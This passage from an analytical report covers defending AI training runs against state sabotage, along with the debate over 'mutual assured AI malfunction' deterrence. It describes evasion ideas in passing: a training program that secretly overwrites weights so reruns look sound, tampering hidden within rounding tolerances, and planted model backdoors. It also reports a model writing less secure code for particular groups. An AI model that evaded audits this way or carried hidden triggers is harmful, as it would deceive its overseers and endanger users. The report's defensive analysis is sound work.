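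Developers can prevent this variation by fixing the order of every sum, which can make some processors wait. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that this reduces throughput by up to 38% in FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for one of the main calculations in a language model, and 25% in its successor. *DASH* (2026) makes part of that calculation up to 1.28 times faster by scheduling the work better. Zheng and colleagues report that fixing the order throughout ByteDance's training changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. They had rewritten some of the programs for this purpose, so training may slow down more at a company that only switches on the standard settings.

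Repeatability seems worth the extra overhead for a large run, since it also makes ordinary faults easier to find. ByteDance's engineers spent 70% less time on debugging. Google requires strict repeatability of its AI supercomputers for testing and detecting failures, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026).

### Repeating a calculation cheaply

Several systems repeat calculations on the GPU that performed them. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. Lei and colleagues compare hashes of the first and second results, which adds little work because training already performs the second calculation. They also check some large matrix multiplications by comparing sums. If C is the product of matrices A and B, the row sums of C should equal A multiplied by the row sums of B, apart from rounding. This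 check takes far less computation than repeating the multiplication. In production, the whole system slowed training by 0.86%, partly because it checked only a random sample of these multiplications.

*SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, goes further by performing every operation twice. It keeps the overhead to 3–14% by using the same repeated calculations and time when the GPU would otherwise be idle. They tested it on at most 32 GPUs.

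These methods catch accidental errors because a faulty chip is unlikely to make the same mistake twice. But a malicious driver can make the same change both times the computation is run, or alter the recorded hash. The methods are therefore useful mainly for filtering out accidental errors.

Research on verifiable training assumes that whoever runs the training may be dishonest. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), an auditor repeats the training on their own hardware, and both sides store hashes of the weights as they go. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from halfway through. If those match, the runs first diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first. They keep halving the part where the runs diverged until they find the first disputed step. For a run of 65,000 steps, 16 comparisons are enough.

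An auditor can check a training run by repeating it, even on a different type of GPU, if the trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds them off and tells the auditor which way it rounded borderline cases. This method reproduced small models exactly, but it requires training the model twice. Purely mathematical proofs of correct training would avoid the second run, but so far they are practical only for much simpler models than these.

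### Why the checker has to be separate

SDCHunter needs at least one healthy replica. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot settle a case in which every replica is corrupt in the same way, but they consider this unlikely because GPUs fail independently. That assumption is reasonable for worn-out chips, but not for a malicious update that the operator installs on every server or for malware that spreads to neighbouring computers, as fast16 did.

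Machines that check training steps need software from a separate source and hardware that an attacker who compromised the training cluster is unlikely to have reached, such as servers from another supplier or an earlier delivery. They also need their own administrators, because anyone who can log in to both systems can falsify both results or find out which steps the operator will check. Attestation can confirm which software a checking machine started with, but not that the software is harmless.

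The training program also needs independent review. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers how states could check each other's training, describes a program that appears to train a model but actually overwrites the weights with values hidden in its "data". Anyone who reran that program would get the same weights and wrongly conclude that the training was sound.

The more a checker differs from the system it checks, the harder it is to compare their results exactly. Identical chips running identical software can agree to the last bit, but they may share the same malicious change. Different chips and software are less likely to share it, but they round differently, so the operator has to allow some disagreement, and a saboteur can hide changes within that allowance. The rounding method from verifiable training would solve this problem if somebody made it work for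 large models. Until then, an operator could use two checkers. One would run independently built software on the same type of chip and compare results exactly. The other would use different chips and look only for larger discrepancies, ideally ones that point in the same direction step after step, since ordinary rounding errors mostly cancel out.

A checker that recomputes 1% of the steps of a 100,000-GPU cluster needs the arithmetic capacity of about 1,000 GPUs, but a single replica of the model may occupy 5,000 or more. Spreading the model over fewer GPUs changes the order of the sums unless the software deliberately preserves it. The checker also needs the weights and training data, so a thief could steal them from the checker as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that rival states use a data centre they both trust. A single company can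 more easily put the checker in a locked room with a one-way link from the training cluster.

### How far back to go

By the time an operator notices corruption, the newest checkpoint probably contains it. The loss revealed corruption 127 steps late on average, and a cluster that saves a checkpoint every 100 steps would save at least one bad checkpoint in that time. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that before Google improved its methods, finding a faulty machine could take many hours and force Google to repeat many steps.

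If corruption is detected immediately, a much smaller correction is enough. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that monitors the weights for suspicious changes and repeats only the latest step when it detects one. This effectively limited the damage from hardware faults in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. After sabotage, repeating the step on the same machines would probably repeat the tampering.

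Operators can use the halving method to find the last clean checkpoint only if they already have a complete, correct run for comparison. Without one, they can recompute the stretch between two checkpoints, but if the results match, they learn only that nothing went wrong in that stretch. The weights may already have been corrupt when it began. To clear a checkpoint completely, they have to recompute every step since the last one they trust. That takes as much computing as training again from there, so they might as well train again and keep the result.

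The random audit can estimate when the attack began with less computation. Suppose it covers 1% of steps and finds its first mismatch at step 50,000. If the attacker corrupted every step from the start of the attack, there is a 95% chance that the attack began within the previous 300 steps, by the same formula as before. At 20 seconds a step, that is 100 minutes. If he corrupted only one step in 100, the operator would have to go back 30,000 steps, or about seven days, for the same confidence. The operator won't know which kind of attack it was until he recomputes more steps around the first mismatch.

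He also needs to have kept a checkpoint that old. For a model with 2 trillion weights, a checkpoint is about 24 terabytes if each weight and its two running averages together need 12 bytes. Saving one a day for 100 days takes 2.4 petabytes, a modest amount for a large cluster. The copies should be in storage where the training servers can add files but not delete them.

As an illustration of the cost, suppose an operator with 100,000 accelerators has to discard ten days of training, and an accelerator costs $2 an hour:

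100,000 × $2 × 24 × 10 = $48 million

This leaves out staff, investigation time and any losses from releasing the model later. At the same price, recomputing 1% of a 100-day run would cost about $4.8 million, plus storage. On these figures alone, the audit would pay for itself if it had more than a one in ten chance of preventing such a loss. It would also catch some faulty chips that standard tests miss.

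## Whether states would sabotage rival AI projects

An operator deciding whether to pay for such an audit needs some idea of how likely a state is to attack. Stuxnet showed that states can carry out this kind of sabotage, and some strategists think competition over AI will give states a strong motive to do so. The best-known version of this view is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They expect states to threaten each other's most ambitious AI projects with sabotage and think this threat could keep the peace.

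### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. A country that alone possessed it might develop weapons its rivals could not resist, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Its rivals would not trust a promise to use it peacefully, so they would try to disable the project before it was finished. Because every government can foresee this, none would dare make an all-out bid for dominance.

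Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither side starts a nuclear war because the other could still strike back. But a state following MAIM attacks first, to prevent something it fears. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this preventive approach with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want states to escalate in steps, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, so that a rival has time to back down.

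The argument works only if rivals can see a dangerous project, disable it in time and avoid a war that would harm them more than the AI would. They also need a strong enough motive. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that China was only about six months behind the United States in AI when they wrote, and could probably steal American models to keep up. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a short lead could become decisive once AI systems do the research on their successors.

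### What a rival can see

Satellite pictures can show a large training cluster, but not what its chips are computing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that better algorithms may matter as much as chips and are much harder to observe. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that cost comparatively little to train. The essay also describes a possible false alarm, in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and prepares to attack.

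Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a red line at many AI systems developing the next generation without human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that companies will approach this line gradually, with each new model doing a little more of the research, so no single step will look like a reason to attack. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, so a foreign intelligence service would have to judge something even the developers don't know.

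Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. The argument is a fair reply to critics who demand a precise line, but it doesn't help a government that can't tell how close its rival is to crossing a vague one.

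Inspections would help, and defenders of MAIM hope the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI considers this circular because a state needs inspections to see that its rival has crossed the line, and must see that before it can credibly threaten sabotage, but would get inspections only by making that threat.

### Delaying a project or stopping it

There is a strong case that states can damage a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest clusters give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that states could block the supply of new AI hardware for months or years. Critics mostly doubt that sabotage could end a project. According to MIRI, developers would notice many attacks on a training run and restore an earlier version of the model. MIRI adds that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

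The essay's author has also taken part in AI war games in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. This result comes from a small sample of people playing roles, but it fits the technical evidence on checkpoints and spare hardware.

Dispersing the computing makes it harder to stop. Suppose a company can spread a training run over ten equal sites, and a saboteur has an 80% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. The chance of disabling all ten is

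0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

or about one in nine. On average two sites survive. If the run needed 100 days on ten sites, it would take about 500 on two, so the saboteur would gain more than a year without ending the project.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that attacks on different sites succeed or fail independently. If all ten sites install the same malicious update, a single attack with an 80% chance of success can disable all of them. Dispersal therefore protects better against missiles and cut cables than against a compromised supplier. Backups don't help with burnt-out transformers or unnoticed sabotage.

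Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* suggests that China could also plant a backdoor in an American model or merely claim to have done so. Either would give the US military a reason not to trust the model with sensitive work. Even a false claim would be difficult to disprove, since no test can rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

Whether the threat of delay deters a rival depends on what the rival hopes to gain. MIRI doubts that a government would give up a chance of world dominance just because sabotage might set it back. To deter it, other states would have to threaten broader attacks, including on targets unrelated to AI, which would raise the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja think delay is still worthwhile because the rival has to spend money on protection and has more time to negotiate. I think they are right, but a state that can only delay its rival has a much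 weaker deterrent than the name "mutual assured AI malfunction" suggests.

### Access that a state cannot show

Estimates of the time available for sabotage differ greatly. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. They cite David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, who thinks the interval could be only days or weeks. Nobody has observed such a process, so there is little evidence for either estimate.

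Preparing for sabotage can take longer than either side's shortest estimates. At Natanz, about three years reportedly passed between the request for Dutch help and the delivery of Stuxnet. A government that waited for a rival to cross a red line before preparing would probably be too late, so it would have to break in while the rival's work still looked harmless.

Secret access is also a poor basis for a threat. A government can display its missiles without making them less useful, but if it reveals that it has a supplier's signing key, the supplier will replace the key. The government can therefore threaten only in general terms, and its rival may think it is bluffing. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

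The access may also disappear while the government waits. If there is a 10% chance each month that a patch or a new server closes it, the chance that it still works after a year is

0.9^12 ≈ 0.28

If a state has three independent ways in, the chance that at least one remains is about 63%. A state that expects to lose its access has a reason to use it early, perhaps before it knows whether the rival's project is dangerous. Faster patching protects operators in general, but it would strengthen this incentive to act early.

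### The risk of war

Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American nuclear policy as Hendrycks and Khoja but draw the opposite conclusion. If the United States might answer a damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, China has a strong reason not to attack American AI projects. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats objections that he and two RAND colleagues made earlier. He says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about the other side's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war. He and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government constantly looking for signs that the other was about to succeed.

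Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. That is partly true, since a frightened government might attack even without a doctrine. But if a government declared a policy of attacking first, its rival would have another reason to be frightened.

Mazarr proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also spread out, conceal and defend their facilities and keep spare capacity. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would seem worth a war. If progress is sudden, a promise made beforehand would be much harder to believe.

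*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise advise against hardening projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. This is bad advice for an operator, because criminals and more reckless states could exploit any weakness left open to cautious governments.

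Delaney has tried to put numbers on the whole argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect superintelligence to leave it almost powerless if only the United States has it. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

His figures give a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that these pressures slow AI by six months or more, because his second step already includes such a delay. He puts that chance at 25%, but 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way. All three inputs are personal guesses, more useful for showing where people disagree than as a forecast.

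### If the victim blames its own engineers

A sabotaged training run may simply look like a bad one. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that a state is interfering with its run. It expects sabotage to produce a disappointing model 80% of the time, and ordinary mistakes to do so 20% of the time. If the model disappoints, the chance of sabotage is

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

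so the company should still think that it probably made a mistake. If three transformers burnt out on the same night instead, and that happened by accident in only one run in a thousand, the same calculation would give about 98%.

Sabotage that a company mistakes for its own error is ideal for a saboteur who wants delay. The engineers look for faults in their own work and nobody searches for the intruder, who can do the same thing to the next run. But the attack fails to deter a rival state, because the company does not know that anyone objected to its project.

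Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever is behind it. That works if the victims know that somebody sabotaged them. But a threat also has to include an offer to stop. If a company doesn't know who is attacking it, it doesn't know whose demands to meet, or whether the attacks would end if it met them. The attacker could privately prove that it was responsible by describing exactly what it changed, but the victim would then know what to repair.

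Uncertainty can also lead a government to blame the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another state's methods and coding style. France took about four weeks to publicly blame Iran for the attack on supermarket freezers, even with traces of the attackers' earlier operations to compare. After an attack on a leading AI project, leaders might feel they had only days to respond. A third country that wanted to set the United States and China against each other could exploit this.

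### Signs of preparation

States have sabotaged rivals' strategic projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and the operation against Iran. These examples show that states are willing to sabotage rivals in general, but they are weaker evidence that a state would sabotage AI projects in China or the United States, which could retaliate on a larger scale than any of those targets could.

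The best evidence that China is preparing for sabotage comes from infrastructure other than AI. In February 2024 American and allied agencies warned that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. Because many of the systems were of little use for spying, the agencies concluded that the group wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis. China denies responsibility.

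Lin (2026) told a commission that advises the US Congress that China can run several such campaigns at once. He also cited a forecast that Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to transport if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan. That forecast is about wartime, and the 2024 warning did not list AI clusters among the targets. Still, a state that has broken into a power company may be able to stop a cluster that the company supplies.

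*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report for the consultancy Gladstone AI, covers weaknesses in the buildings, suppliers, staff and networks of American AI projects. According to TIME, it concludes that existing weaknesses could doom a government superintelligence project from the start. Harris and Harris also say they heard of two attacks on the AI data centres of leading American companies. One was a theft of intellectual property, and the other targeted a component whose loss would have shut the site for months.

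The second incident would be important evidence of intent, but the report does not identify the company, the attackers or the people who described it, and the public version is redacted. Some secrecy is reasonable when the subject is how to attack data centres, but readers can't check whether the incident happened as described or whether a state was involved. The report is a reason to investigate these weaknesses, and its general points about suppliers match better documented cases, but it doesn't establish that a state has tried to sabotage an AI cluster.

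Some evidence also suggests that governments do not yet think in terms of MAIM. Mazarr says most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has observed sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Perhaps governments see no need for it yet, or perhaps a successful operation would remain secret.

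An intruder who gets into a rival's cluster could also steal the model and help their country catch up. As long as theft is easy, most states will probably prefer to steal. If better security makes theft much harder but leaves the cooling systems or training data open to tampering, sabotage may become relatively more attractive.

### The Gulf strikes

Iran's drone attacks in March 2026 showed that a state would attack large commercial data centres in a war. According to the consultancy BCG, the data centres' operator reported structural damage in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks seriously impaired several availability zones in the Emirates. An availability zone is a group of data centres with its own power and network connections, so that a failure in one zone should not affect the others. This protects against local breakdowns, but several zones in one region can be within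 range of the same drones. The operator told customers to switch to backups and, if necessary, move their work to another region.

The Australian Lowy Institute says data centres are easy targets because they are large, their coolers and generators stand in the open, and they need to be near good supplies of power and water. Big cloud companies can move work elsewhere, but this becomes much harder when a government has built its classified systems into a particular site. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* adds that technology companies have no air defences of their own, and calls on the US government to announce how it would treat an attack on a data centre.

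The strikes are weak evidence of whether a state would secretly corrupt a training run. Iran was already fighting openly, did not need to hide the damage and hit cloud facilities that served many customers. A covert saboteur would act in peacetime, need years of access and lose much of the benefit if anyone noticed. The defences also differ, because moving a job to another region protects it from drones but not from a poisoned data set or malicious software package that moves with it.

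The strikes are still relevant to one premise of MAIM, because the attacked country's allies did not treat damage to data centres as exceptional enough to require a nuclear response. This offers only limited reassurance that a strike on an American or Chinese AI project would be treated the same way, since the Gulf sites were in smaller countries and already in a war zone.

### China's fear of American technology

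Chinese officials worry about sabotage too. Lohn (2026), testifying to the same commission as Lin, said that China may fear relying on foreign technology that its makers could cut off in a crisis. He added that Chinese leaders know developers might build hidden triggers into AI systems. China's demand that Nvidia explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip fits this concern. According to Lohn, China promotes its own chips even if that means near-term shortages.

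Lohn also mentions a test by the American security company CrowdStrike, which found that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. A saboteur might plant this kind of behaviour, but it could also be an accidental result of training the model to follow political rules. Whatever the cause, the finding gives both governments a reason to distrust models from the other country.

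If China stops using American chips and software, the United States will have fewer ways to sabotage or observe Chinese AI projects. That would weaken MAIM, which requires each side to remain somewhat exposed to the other.

### Security levels and who has to follow them

The most influential standard for protecting AI companies comes from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. It defines five security levels by the attackers they should be able to stop:

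| Level | Attacker | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence service in a normal operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Strongest states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

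RAND designed these levels mainly to prevent the theft of weights. A company could therefore protect its weights at level 5 while all its chillers ran the same firmware, or while it trained on poisoned text from the web. A rating for protection against sabotage would have to cover power, cooling, data and recovery as well, and include a test of how long the company takes to restore a clean training run.

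IAPS recommends that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology write a security standard specifically for AI data centres, starting with current good practice and adding protection against states later. It also wants companies and governments to share reports of incidents and near misses. In 2023 OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach because it believed the attacker had no link to a foreign government. Sharing would be especially useful against sabotage, because a company whose servers fail in an odd way will probably blame the hardware, but might look for an attacker if it learned that two other companies had the same fault in the same supplier's firmware.

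The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes making AI data centres the 17th official critical infrastructure sector, with federal minimum standards for digital and physical security. In August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) called for a similar designation. The minimum standards would matter more than the designation, which imposes few duties on companies by itself.

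The measures that the United States had adopted by late 2026 cover only parts of the problem:

| Measure | Binding? | Relevance to sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Yes, for large developers | They must publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | Yes for the Pentagon, and for contractors once it is in their contracts | Requires a security framework for AI the Pentagon buys |
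| Bulk-power order of August 2026 | Yes, once the Energy Secretary acts on particular equipment | Covers some substations, but not cooling |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No | Six technology companies promised internal controls and outside auditors |
| RAND's levels | No, unless a contract requires them | Designed mainly against theft |

The California law also requires developers to report serious incidents, but it counts tampering with weights as one only if somebody dies or is injured. A company that lost six months to a corrupted training run would not have to report it under that provision.

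### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported. The two governments planned another exchange by November. The channel does not require either government to stop sabotaging the other or to answer truthfully.

It could still help with accidents. If a cooling failure destroys part of an American cluster, the United States can ask China about it before deciding how to respond. China would deny involvement whether or not it was guilty, so a denial alone would prove little. Technical evidence would be more persuasive, but sharing it might require the United States to reveal how it monitors its networks, and China to reveal how much it knows about those networks.

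The channel may be more useful when a government has lost control of its own malware. The makers of Stuxnet could not recall it after it spread beyond its target. In a similar case, a government willing to admit that the code was its own could tell the other side which machines are at risk and how to remove the code.
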